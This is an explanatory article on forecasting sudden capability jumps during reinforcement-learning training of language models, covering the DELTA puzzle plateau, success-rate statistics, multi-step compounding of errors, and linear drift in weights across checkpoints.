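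A test's average score can hide a lot of change on individual problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, October 2026) examined 18 models trained from one of two base models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B or Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B included one trained on a single problem and another trained with spurious rewards. Duan generally sampled each base model 256 times per problem and each trained model 64 times, then selected problems that the base model solved at least once but in fewer than about 10% of attempts. The main analysis covered 156 such problems for the first base model and 249 for the second.

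Trained models from different groups largely improved on the same problems. To measure this, Duan repeatedly split the runs into two halves and correlated their average gains. Duan used these correlations to estimate the highest correlation with the average gain that any predictor could expect to reach, and called it the noise ceiling. It was about 0.9 for both base models. In single runs, however, gains were much less consistent. Only 28% of the variation in a run's gains was shared between runs for the first base model and 36% for the second, and most of the rest was specific to the run.

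Signals available before training explained less than half of the shared part. A signal whose correlation with the average gain is ρ explains ρ²/c² of the predictable variation, where c is the ceiling. The base model's own success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for the first model and 0.29 for the second. A larger model's success rate on the same problems had correlations of 0.52 and 0.45, explaining 30% and 24% of the predictable variation. Combining all the signals added nothing. For the first base model, Duan also tried labels for a problem's topic and for whether it needed a key insight, which explained about 2%.

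The signals did about twice as well at predicting accuracy after training, explaining 54% and 58%. Problems that the base model solves more often usually remain among the easier ones after training, even if training hardly changed how often the model solves them. The same difference between final accuracy and gain weakens the pass@k forecast.

The best predictor of a new run's gains was the gains of a single existing model that another group had trained from the same base model. The two sets of gains correlated at 0.52 for the first base model and 0.34 for the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the earlier signals combined. Some of this advantage is artificial. Both gains subtract the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so if that estimate is too low by chance, both gains look too large. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, which was still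 better than the alternatives. The method requires that someone has already trained the same base model, since the two base models improved on largely different problems.

Gains from fixing the answer format were especially consistent. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often failed to end with a boxed answer on many problems, and Duan excluded the worst of these problems from the main analysis. Including them raised the shared part of the variation in a single run's gains from 36% to 87%. Counting responses without a final boxed answer before training is therefore an easy way to anticipate this kind of jump.

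Duan compared models only before and after training, so the study predicts where gains will appear but not when. The study also excluded problems that the base model never solved in the initial sampling.

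## The DELTA puzzles: 450 steps near zero, then near-perfect scores

A jump would be hardest to foresee on problems like those Duan excluded. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such a jump in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a family of puzzles, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its answers were correct. Then its success rate rose rapidly to nearly 100%. The puzzles belong to DELTA, a set of programming problems the team built to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model procedures it could not carry out before.

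### Grokking in supervised learning

Sun and colleagues call the rise grokking, a term that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Grokking* for a different kind of training. Power and colleagues trained a small network on half the entries in a table of division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network got almost all of that half right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

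That network received the right answer to every training example from the start, and only its held-out score lagged. In DELTA, the training score stayed flat because the model had produced hardly any correct answers to learn from. The two plateaus probably have different causes, though they look alike on a chart.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes quantities inside the network that grow gradually during supervised grokking while held-out accuracy is still flat. Researchers typically derive these quantities from the finished network and then compute them for earlier checkpoints, so nobody could have tracked them during the original training run. Sun and colleagues report no such measurement for DELTA.

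### A puzzle language that no model had seen

In Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010, the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the strip of coloured tape each one carries. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language with two main components. A puller removes the front piece of tape and routes the robot according to that piece's colour, and a painter adds a piece to the back. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the end node and rejects one that hits a dead end or circles forever. In a blog post, Sun and colleagues compare this setup to a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) that can read only at the left end of its tape and write only at the right.

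No model could have memorised the answers during pre-training, so recall could not have inflated scores as it did for Qwen on MATH-500. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, the text language was new, and the team wrote its own puzzles instead of reusing the game's.

The model may already have known the general method before training. In the puzzle family called HAS, the factory must accept any tape that contains a given pattern, such as blue-red-red-red. The standard solution is a finite-state machine, which keeps track of how much of the pattern has appeared so far. In a failed attempt that Sun and colleagues published, the untrained model already proposes one, but it omits the keyword that makes a node a puller, and it rejects the robot at the first wrong colour instead of starting the match again. The trained model corrects both mistakes on the same puzzle.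 This is only one failed attempt, but it suggests that training taught the model to carry out a plan it could already describe. That makes the result harder to place in the debate over whether training adds abilities or only sharpens old ones.

### Three ways of rewarding the same model

The HAS family has 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Sun and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, and tried three reward schemes.

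The first reward scheme gave 1 to a program that passed every test case and 0 to anything else. Training stalled because GRPO had nothing to reinforce when no program in a group passed them all.

The second gave partial credit equal to the share of test cases passed. The reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of answers were fully correct. Sun and colleagues don't explain why it levelled off, but partial credit can reward a program that doesn't look for the pattern at all. A factory that rejects every robot passes each test whose tape lacks the pattern. If half of the tests were of that kind, it would earn 0.5, and a program that tried to match the pattern and got it slightly wrong could easily score lower.

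The third scheme used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. This run had the 450-step plateau and the rise to nearly 100%. Its second stage used the same reward as the run that stalled, so the warm-up explains the different result. Sun and colleagues report that 1,000 steps took three days on 16 H100 chips. At that speed, the plateau lasted about 32 hours.

The published descriptions leave very uncertain how often the model was fully solving puzzles at the switch. Full solutions made up less than 0.01% of answers under partial credit alone, but the description of the warm-up gives only "less than 1%". The first figure would mean at most one correct answer every 13 steps, while the second allows nearly eight per step.

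### Other models, other tasks and a collapse

A 14-billion-parameter model from a different family, Nemotron, showed the same plateau and rise on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct also showed them on REGEX, a family of Manufactoria puzzles in which the tape must match a more general pattern. The model could occasionally solve REGEX puzzles before training, and training with the all-or-nothing reward alone worked, though slowly and with some reversals. A 100-step warm-up made progress faster and steadier.

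The success rate in the REGEX run also collapsed when training continued after the model had mastered the puzzles. Sun and colleagues recommend stabilising the training or stopping early, but they don't describe any signal before the collapse.

The other task, BouncingSim, asks for a Python function that predicts where balls will be after bouncing inside polygons that may rotate or move. The model trained on 6,000 of the easiest problems with the all-or-nothing reward throughout, since it could already solve a few. Its success rate stayed near zero for so long that the run would have looked like a failure at step 150, but it jumped to about 70% around step 200 of 300. A plateau can therefore occur even when the starting success rate is above zero.

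Tests on new problems confirm that the BouncingSim jump was a gain in ability, not only in training reward. The trained model solved 70–85% of new problems at the same difficulty and 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds of motion it had practised separately. It solved only a few percent of hard problems and almost none whose starting conditions make the motion perfectly periodic.

The learning curve has the same shape in these repetitions, but they don't show how much its timing varies. The published settings list a single random seed, and Sun and colleagues don't report how long the plateau lasts with other seeds, so it is unclear whether "about 450 steps" is typical of this setup or partly luck.

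### How small a success rate the log can reveal

Each step in these runs sampled 16 answers to each of 48 puzzles, or 768 answers. The lowest nonzero success rate measurable in one step is therefore 1/768, or 0.13%. When the model's true success rate is below that, the measured rate is exactly zero at most steps, even though the model sometimes succeeds.

| True success rate | Average successes per step | Steps with no success | Steps needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
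|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 | 0.04% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 46% | 4 |
| 0.01% | 0.077 | 93% | 39 |
| 0.001% | 0.0077 | 99% | 390 |

The last column follows from a piece of statistics called the rule of three. If the success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives, for small p,

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If n attempts have all failed, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends this rule to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without seeing a particular complication.

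The upper limit of 2.3% after 128 failures applies to a single puzzle. If the test before training covered the 100 held-out puzzles, it included 12,800 failed attempts, and the upper limit on the average success rate falls to 0.023%. At that rate, training would still produce a correct answer about once every six steps. The stalled run is better evidence that the rate was tiny, because it tested another 76,800 answers every 100 steps.

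The rule is harder to apply to a model that is changing. After 39 steps without a success, the average rate over those steps was probably below 0.01%, but the current rate could be much higher. If the current rate had just risen to 0.3%, the latest step would still contain no successes about 10% of the time.

Growth in a low success rate also takes time to detect. At 0.1%, 20 steps produce about 15 correct answers, and at 0.2% they produce about 31. Chance typically shifts these counts by four to six, so an observer would need roughly 20 steps at each rate to recognise a doubling with reasonable confidence. That is short compared with a plateau of 450 steps, so an observer could in principle have seen growth in the log well before the jump.

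A separate test can measure lower success rates than the training log can. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling answers to a problem until one or two are correct, then estimating the success rate from the number of attempts. The method suits tasks like these programs, where guessing never works. But it takes a lot of computation, since a puzzle with a success rate of 0.01% needs about 10,000 answers on average to get one success, as many as 13 training steps produce.

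### What an observer could have seen during the plateau

Partial credit was the earliest sign of progress, rising during the warm-up while full solutions were still extremely rare. It could not have shown when the jump would come, because it had levelled off before the 450 steps began. A rise in partial credit also did not always lead to a jump. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape, partial credit rose modestly and levelled off, but the model never produced a full solution. In the HAS run that kept partial credit throughout, it rose early in the same way, but no jump followed.

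The rare full solutions are a better candidate because they appeared in the HAS run after the warm-up but never in the PREPEND run. The model generated about 346,000 answers during the HAS plateau. Even at an average success rate of 0.01%, the log would have contained about 35 correct programs, and at 0.1%, about 350. Anyone who read them would have known, perhaps hundreds of steps before the jump, that the model could solve these puzzles.

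Sun and colleagues also found evidence that the rarity of successes determined how long the plateau lasted. They saved the model's correct answers and, when a puzzle came up again, added as many as three of them to the new group. Scores then began to rise earlier but climbed more slowly. Showing the model which test cases it had failed and letting it continue its answer also made scores rise earlier, but training became less stable.

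Forecasting when the jump would come required knowing how fast the success rate was growing, but the written account gives only an upper limit of 1%. Steady doubling doesn't fit a sudden jump well. If the rate had climbed from 0.01% to 1% over 450 steps, it would have doubled about every 68 steps and taken about 380 more steps to rise from 1% to 50%. A sharper rise means growth sped up near the end, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted the jump too late. Growth may well have sped up because all 742 puzzles have much the same solution, so a correct program for one pattern teaches the model something about the rest. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives plateaus of this shape mathematically for tasks with many steps.

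The average also doesn't show how successes are spread over the puzzles. An average of 0.13% could mean that the model solves every puzzle once in about 740 attempts, or that it always solves one puzzle and never the others. In the second case GRPO learns nothing, because the attempts in each group are all right or all wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the share of training tasks with at least one correct answer, which would distinguish the two cases. Each puzzle came up about 29 times during the plateau in the HAS run, so this share would have been easy to record.

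Failed answers may contain some information too. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model fails on every attempt and then solves. For each failed answer, they compared the model's uncertainty about its next token early in the answer with its uncertainty over the whole answer. In mathematics runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's uncertainty was more concentrated near the beginning in failed answers to questions it was about to solve. This may be because the model was still choosing between several approaches.

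The signal was weak when Zhu and colleagues tried it on programming problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Given one problem that the model solved at the next step and one that it didn't, the signal ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also chose how much of each answer to count as "early" using the same data, so the figure would probably be lower on new problems. The signal also gives only one step of notice, which would be of little use to anyone monitoring a run.

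The signal may also partly identify questions whose success rate was already above zero. In one of the mathematics runs, about 120 training questions went from unsolved to solved, but about 116 went from solved to unsolved. Many of these "jumps" were probably chance, because with 64 attempts per question, a question that the model solves 1% of the time will appear solved in nearly half of all tests. Identifying such questions could still help during a plateau like DELTA's, where a rate of 0.01% is hard to distinguish from zero, but nobody has reported trying the signal there.

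Sun and colleagues report no response lengths, entropy or word counts for the HAS run, so those signals remain untested on the clearest published jump.

### The experimenters decided whether a jump would come

After the warm-up, the HAS model's full-solution rate stayed negligible under continued partial credit, but the model eventually mastered the family under the all-or-nothing reward. Nobody could have predicted the outcome from measurements of the model at the end of the warm-up without knowing which reward came next.

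The choice of earlier training puzzles mattered just as much. Sun and colleagues ran another experiment that replaced the partial-credit warm-up with easier puzzle families. The model first practised three basic families, then either REGEX or COMPR, and finally HAS. REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult, but REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns, while COMPR involves reading the tape as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The model mastered HAS almost completely after practising REGEX, but its success rate on HAS stayed low after COMPR. Someone tracking only the model's scores on the practice puzzles could have missed this difference.

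Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same dependence on a task outside programming. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one of its ten branches, each ten nodes long. It never succeeded, even after training with each of four algorithms, two of which reward individual reasoning steps. Those two judge a step by whether answers that continue from it are correct, so they have nothing to reward when every continuation fails. DELTA's test cases avoid this problem because a program can pass some of them without being fully correct.

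Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to write the continuations for one of these methods. At least about half of the steps then received a non-zero score, but the model being trained still solved nothing and often repeated the same words. As with PREPEND, a richer training signal did not guarantee a later jump.

The model learned the hard task, with no change to the algorithm, when an equal number of easier networks with five branches of five nodes was mixed into its training data. Mixing in networks with two branches of five nodes, or five branches of two nodes, did not help. In both runs the training reward stopped rising at about 0.5 because the model had learned only the easy half of its data. After training on two-branch networks, it often explored only two of the ten branches in the hard networks before answering.

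## Multi-step problems: how steady gains per step become sudden success

On many of the tasks where jumps occur, one wrong step makes the whole answer wrong. A single misrouted robot can make a DELTA program fail, and a path through a star-shaped network fails at the first wrong node. A model can therefore get steadily better at each step while its success on whole problems stays near zero, and then start solving them within a short stretch of training.

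Suppose a problem has N steps, all of which must be correct, and the model gets each one right with probability p. Its chance of solving the problem is then

P = p^N

With five steps, increasing the accuracy per step, p, from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the chance of solving the whole problem, P, from 0.24% to 17%. With 50 steps, increasing p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises P from 0.5% to 61%. In the second case, p rises by only a tenth, but P becomes more than 100 times as large.

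If per-step accuracy p rises evenly from 0.90, by 0.01 every 100 updates (training steps), success on a 50-step problem reaches only 7.7% after 500 updates and then climbs to 61% over the next 400. This acceleration is gradual, but an all-or-nothing reward makes the curve steeper because GRPO needs a mix of right and wrong answers in a group to learn from it. With 16 answers per question, about 4% of groups contain this mix when the success rate on the whole problem is 0.24%, compared with about 95% when it is 17%.

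### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that p stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested the first two assumptions with a simple task. Models had to keep a running total of numbers from a list, adding one number per turn and writing no reasoning. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still error-free by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the error-free share would not fall below half until turn 69.

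Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models reacted to their own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further than it did with a correct history. The wrong totals did not have this effect on models that reason before answering. DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not carry out even four additions in one turn, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100.

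In other ways, long problems are easier than the formula predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk of error and that models often correct themselves mid-answer. If so, N should count only the difficult decisions, and routine text can double an answer's length with little loss of accuracy.

Differences between problems have a similar effect. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time on half of its five-step problems and 50% of the time on the other half, its average step accuracy is 74.5%. From that average, the formula predicts 23% success, but the true figure is 49%. A team that tracked only the average would expect whole-problem success to rise later than it does.

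### Is the jump only in the scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used the same formula in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to study "emergent abilities", which large language models seemed to have and smaller ones to lack entirely. They attributed most of these jumps to the way researchers score answers. They tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size when only a fully correct answer counted, but the improvement was smooth when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers.

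Schaeffer and colleagues also generated more test questions and found that the smaller models, which had appeared unable to do the task, scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gives full marks or none on a multiple-choice question. They acknowledge in a footnote that errors in different tokens aren't independent.

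Finer scoring doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested pre-training checkpoints on two collections of exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and this was still true when the score was the probability of the correct option.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument also needs adjusting for RLVR, where the all-or-nothing score is usually the reward itself. That score determines which answers the model learns from, so replacing it, as DELTA did with partial credit, changes the training as well as the chart.

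A jump in whole-task success matters in practice even if every step improved smoothly, because people usually need the finished result. A 50-step calculation with one wrong step gives a wrong answer. Under the formula's assumptions, Sinha and colleagues derive the number of steps H that a model can complete with a success rate of s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 98% accuracy on each step can finish a 34-step task about half the time. At 99%, it can finish a 69-step task equally often. This gain of one percentage point halves the error rate, which doubles the length of task the model can finish at that success rate.

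### Training on single operations

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a direct test of the formula in reinforcement learning. They argue that improvements in individual steps can add up to a new skill. Their software, Algebrarium, generates problems in small invented algebraic systems so that a model can't answer from memory. One of the four systems combines groups of three letters by adding their positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other three systems use coded moves along a line, knitting instructions that can cancel out, and turns of a Rubik's cube.

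The team trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 updates. All 12,800 training problems required one operation, while the 800 test problems required two to five. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards. The average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

The model could probably solve some of these problems occasionally from the start. At a success rate of 0.24%, as in the five-step example with p = 0.3, all 128 attempts would fail about 73% of the time.

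To measure step accuracy, the team posed each operation of a test problem separately, supplying the correct results of the earlier operations. They multiplied these accuracies and compared the product with success on the whole problem. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. A correlation of 0.69 is substantial but leaves about half of the variation unexplained. Some correlation would also appear under almost any theory, because problems with more operations have smaller products and are harder.

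Training made some skills worse. Llama and Gemma models often gained most on the operations they had been worst at, but they lost accuracy on some they had already mastered. Qwen models lost much less. If accuracy on one step of a five-step problem falls from 95% to 50%, success on the whole problem falls by nearly half, however accurate the other four steps are.

The experiment compared models before and after training, so it doesn't show how long an observer would have had between the rise in step accuracy and the rise in whole-problem success. The rise in step accuracy also wasn't gradual, since the average reward on single operations started near zero and climbed sharply before levelling off.

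### Perfect steps without a solution

Later experiments showed that a model can master every operation and still be unable to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Qu fine-tuned three small models on both operations until they were almost perfect at each, then tested them on sequences of two to four operations.

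With p close to 1, the formula predicts success on nearly every sequence, but none of the models solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu then trained them with GRPO for 150 updates, using three random seeds. For comparison, Qu also trained versions that had first seen 100 worked examples of combined operations.

| Model | Both operations mastered: success before → after GRPO | With 100 combined examples: before → after GRPO |
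|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% |

Before GRPO, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes gave GRPO something to reinforce. Neither step accuracy nor the 150 test problems had revealed this advantage, and finding it required sampling on the training problems.

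Step accuracy can also underestimate what a model can do. Qu prepared other versions that had practised the first operation by itself but had seen the second only within 300 combined examples. They performed the second operation correctly at most 1% of the time when tested on it by itself. Yet GRPO raised their success on whole sequences from below 1% to between 17% and 40%, so they could evidently carry out the operation in the context where they had learned it.

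*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them. The models had to update data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single insertions and deletions usually improved those operations but gave little or no gain on mixed sequences. Training on sequences improved both. The same difference appeared in a small test in which models had to call software tools.

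*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports a similar gap. Reinforcement learning on separate operations raised accuracy on combined problems by 10 percentage points, while training on combined problems raised it by 37.8.

He and colleagues explain the gap with an upper limit on the chance of failure:

chance of failing the whole problem ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on the single steps used in training. C measures how thinly that training covers the situations that arise inside a longer problem, and is at least T for a problem of T steps. If single-step training never includes some of these situations, such as choosing which of two branches to work on next, no such limit exists, and even perfect step accuracy does not guarantee any success on the longer problem.

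Algebrarium's problems probably suited single-step training better. Each problem uses one rule for combining elements, and the result of each operation has the same form as the input to the next. The rules were also new to the models, so step accuracy had a lot of room to improve. These differences can't be the whole explanation, since He and colleagues found only marginal gains on long sequences even when every step was an insertion.

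### Why learning stalls and then speeds up

p^N can describe a jump during training only if something raises p, the success rate per step, while the model still fails at whole problems. In Algebrarium, single-operation problems raised p. In an ordinary run on whole problems, a correct step earns a reward only if the rest of the answer is also correct.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) derives when rewarding the final answer favours the right step. It divides the chance of success when the model takes a given step by the chance when it doesn't. The average update makes the step more common if this ratio is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. With a weak base model, a correct early step may lead to later mistakes so often that it brings no advantage, and training can then settle on a wrong procedure. The analysis assumes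 that sampling continues until the model succeeds, so the result covers the direction of learning but not how long it takes to find the first correct answer.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, by Huang, Wen and colleagues, examines how long the wait lasts. In their task, a model receives a starting state and a list of L instructions, each of which changes the state. It writes down the state after every instruction but is rewarded only for the final state. The model can already carry out any single instruction almost perfectly. It has to learn which instruction to use at each point, the kind of skill that Qu's models lacked.

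Let D be the model's margin per step, meaning the probability it gives to the correct next state minus the probability it gives to an unrelated one. Huang and colleagues prove that, when other wrong choices are rare enough, the learning signal from problems of length L is proportional to

D^L × (1 − D)

The first factor is roughly the success rate, apart from lucky guesses. The second shrinks as the model has fewer mistakes left to correct. The table shows the value of this expression, multiplied by 1,000, for three lengths.

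| Margin per step, D | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 50 | 1.4 | 0.00003 |
| 0.90 | 59 | 21 | 0.9 |
| 0.98 | 18 | 15 | 8.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

At a margin of 0.70, the model learns much only from the five-step problems. What it learns from them also raises D on longer problems, and by 0.90 the 15-step problems contribute about a third as much as the five-step ones. The 15-step problems can become the main source of learning before the model has exhausted the short ones. If the training data has no problems between 5 and 45 steps long, the model depends on the short problems for longer, even as it learns less from them.

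The gap is wider in the full theory than in this table. A longer problem splits the model's attention among more instructions, so at any given moment D is lower for long problems than for short ones. By the time D is high enough on a much longer problem, the model makes almost no mistakes on the short ones and gets almost no signal from them.

The theorems describe training on an equal mix of problem lengths, each R times the previous one. Huang and colleagues count a length as visible when the model solves 1% of its problems and as mastered at 99%. If R is very large, meaning that it grows with the number of possible states, d, then after the model masters one length, the next stays below 1% for a time proportional to d^(C−1). The constant C depends on the model's pre-trained skill and is unrelated to the C in the limit on failures. The rise from 1% to 99% then takes far less time than the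 wait.

If R is a moderate constant of at least 2, the wait is at most proportional to d^(CR/(C+R) − 1). For example, C = 6 and R = 3 would reduce it from d⁵ to d. Success at each length still rises quickly once it becomes visible, but progress looks steady because success at the next length starts to rise soon after.

These results rest on strong assumptions:

- The network has one attention layer, and its skill at single instructions is fixed throughout training.
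- At the start, it pays equal attention to all the instructions.
- The order of the instructions matters, and a wrong sequence almost never reaches the right state by accident.
- The number of states is extremely large.
- Training follows the average update exactly, without the randomness of sampling a limited number of answers.

The last assumption probably makes plateaus look easier to escape than they are. A real run with a tiny average signal usually samples no correct answers, and two of Qu's models learned nothing in that situation. The theory also treats difficulty purely as length, whereas a hard mathematics problem may require an idea that easier ones don't. It is therefore a possible but untested explanation for the shape of the DELTA jump.

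### Tests on a small network and on multiplication

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network like the one in their proofs, with 96 states arranged in a circle. The order of moves doesn't matter on a circle, which departs from the theorem's assumptions, but they consider the effect mild at these lengths. When they trained on a single length, the network learned 5-step problems almost perfectly, but performance on 15-step and 45-step problems stayed nearly flat.

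Mixing problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps shortened the plateaus, and progress at each length carried over to the next. With a mix of only 5 and 35 steps, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero for the entire run. This result confirms that a wide gap between lengths causes a plateau, but the predicted jump at the end of the plateau did not occur.

They then trained two language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, to multiply two numbers of equal length. Each run lasted 1,000 GRPO updates, with eight answers per question. Every 25 updates, they tested the model on 200 new problems of each length, including lengths it wasn't training on.

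When trained on numbers of a single length, the smaller model passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates for three-digit and four-digit numbers, and it also improved on neighbouring lengths. When trained on five-digit numbers, it scored zero throughout. Long multiplication of four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products and five-digit numbers take 25, so the formula predicts a steep fall in the initial success rate. The larger model learned from four, five or six digits and generalised to problems of up to nine digits.

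*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes a similar limit in an experiment that trained separate models on subsets of increasing difficulty. The models trained on easy subsets improved meaningfully, while those trained on hard subsets improved little or not at all.

For the mixed runs, Huang and colleagues compared closely spaced lengths with widely spaced ones:

| Model | Narrow gaps (digits) | Wide gaps (digits) |
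|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

When the gaps between lengths were narrow, accuracy on each length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the next shorter one had improved substantially, and even the longest reached non-trivial accuracy. When the gaps were wide, accuracy on the middle length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates.

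The smaller model provides the better comparison because its longest problems had nine digits in both mixes. It failed on these problems when trained on the wide-gap mix, even though they made up a third of that mix and only a seventh of the narrow-gap one. The larger model's wide-gap mix also contained much harder problems, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from the effect of 18-digit numbers.

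### What moves during the plateau

In the theory's wide-gap case, both reward curves look flat during the plateau because success rates are already above 99% on the shorter problems and still below 1% on the longer ones. But the margin per step keeps growing, because the model still learns from its few remaining mistakes on short problems. This growth would show up as a fall in the failure rate on short problems, for example from 1% to 0.1%, which is too small to see on an ordinary reward curve and takes thousands of test answers to measure.

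Testing on problems of intermediate length would make the progress easier to see. In the earlier example, the model's step accuracy starts at 0.90 and rises by 0.01 every 100 updates. It reaches 50% success on 10-step problems after about 330 updates, on 20-step problems after 660 and on 50-step problems after 860. A team that tested on 10-step problems would see success pass 50% about 530 updates before it did on 50-step problems, when the reward curve for the 50-step problems was still at about 3%. Testing on 20-step problems would give about 200 updates' notice.

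These tests don't have to be part of the training data, but someone has to choose the lengths and start measuring before the rise. The multiplication runs included such tests, and with narrow gaps, accuracy improved on shorter numbers before longer ones. Huang and colleagues don't report how many updates separated the two improvements, and any lead shorter than 25 updates would have fallen between two measurements.

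Success on slightly easier problems is probably a better warning of a jump than accuracy on isolated steps, because it also requires the model to choose and connect the steps. In Qu's experiment, near-perfect step accuracy would have been a false alarm for both Qwen models, while the versions that scored almost zero on one operation went on to improve. Success on easier problems can also be a false alarm. In the wide-gap multiplication runs, the models learned the shortest problems but still solved none of the longest by the end. A longer run might have reached them, but the theory does not specify how many updates a real language model needs, so an observer at update 1,000 could not have known whether the jump would come late or not at all.

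## Steady drift in the weights: predicting later checkpoints from earlier ones

A reward curve can look flat while the model's weights keep changing. If the weights follow a regular path, engineers could use the early part of a run to predict the later model and test it before training gets there. Researchers have found such regular paths in many RLVR runs, and two teams have used them to construct later checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from earlier ones.

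### Straight lines through weights and probabilities

In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took each weight that changed during a run and fitted a straight line to its value at each checkpoint against the training step. (This is a different team from those behind Algebrarium and the one-problem experiment.) They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the weight's value that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every point lies on the line.

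They also tracked the model's output. Before training, the model generated 64 solutions to each of a set of AIME 2024 problems. At every checkpoint, the team fed the same solutions back in and recorded each token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the log-probabilities comes from changes in the model, not from differences in what it wrote.

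The study covers 12 RLVR runs and, for comparison, one run of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The RLVR runs used three algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In all 12, the median R² was above 0.7 for both weights and tokens. Depending on the run, 70% to 82% of weights and 60% to 74% of tokens had an R² above 0.7. The table shows some of the medians.

| Training run | Weights | Tokens |
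|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| Same model, learning rate ten times higher | 0.835 | 0.783 |
| Same model, simpler optimizer (SGD) | 0.810 | 0.768 |
| Qwen3-8B base model, GRPO | 0.868 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO | 0.750 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.426 | 0.344 |

### Noisy rewards as an explanation

Straight lines are surprising because a language model is highly nonlinear. They may look straight only because RLVR changes the weights very little, and almost any curve looks straight over a short enough distance. But weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7, and the linear trend persisted at a learning rate high enough to damage the model's accuracy. It also persisted after a switch from the usual optimizer, AdamW, which smooths successive updates. The trend appeared without earlier fine-tuning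 too, in the Qwen3-8B run, which started directly from a base model.

Wang and colleagues propose that the cause is noise in the reward. A good step receives a penalty if the model makes a mistake later in the answer, and a bad step receives a reward if the model recovers. Over many answers, these errors largely cancel out, leaving a push towards patterns that recur in successful answers. The direction of this push changes little during the run.

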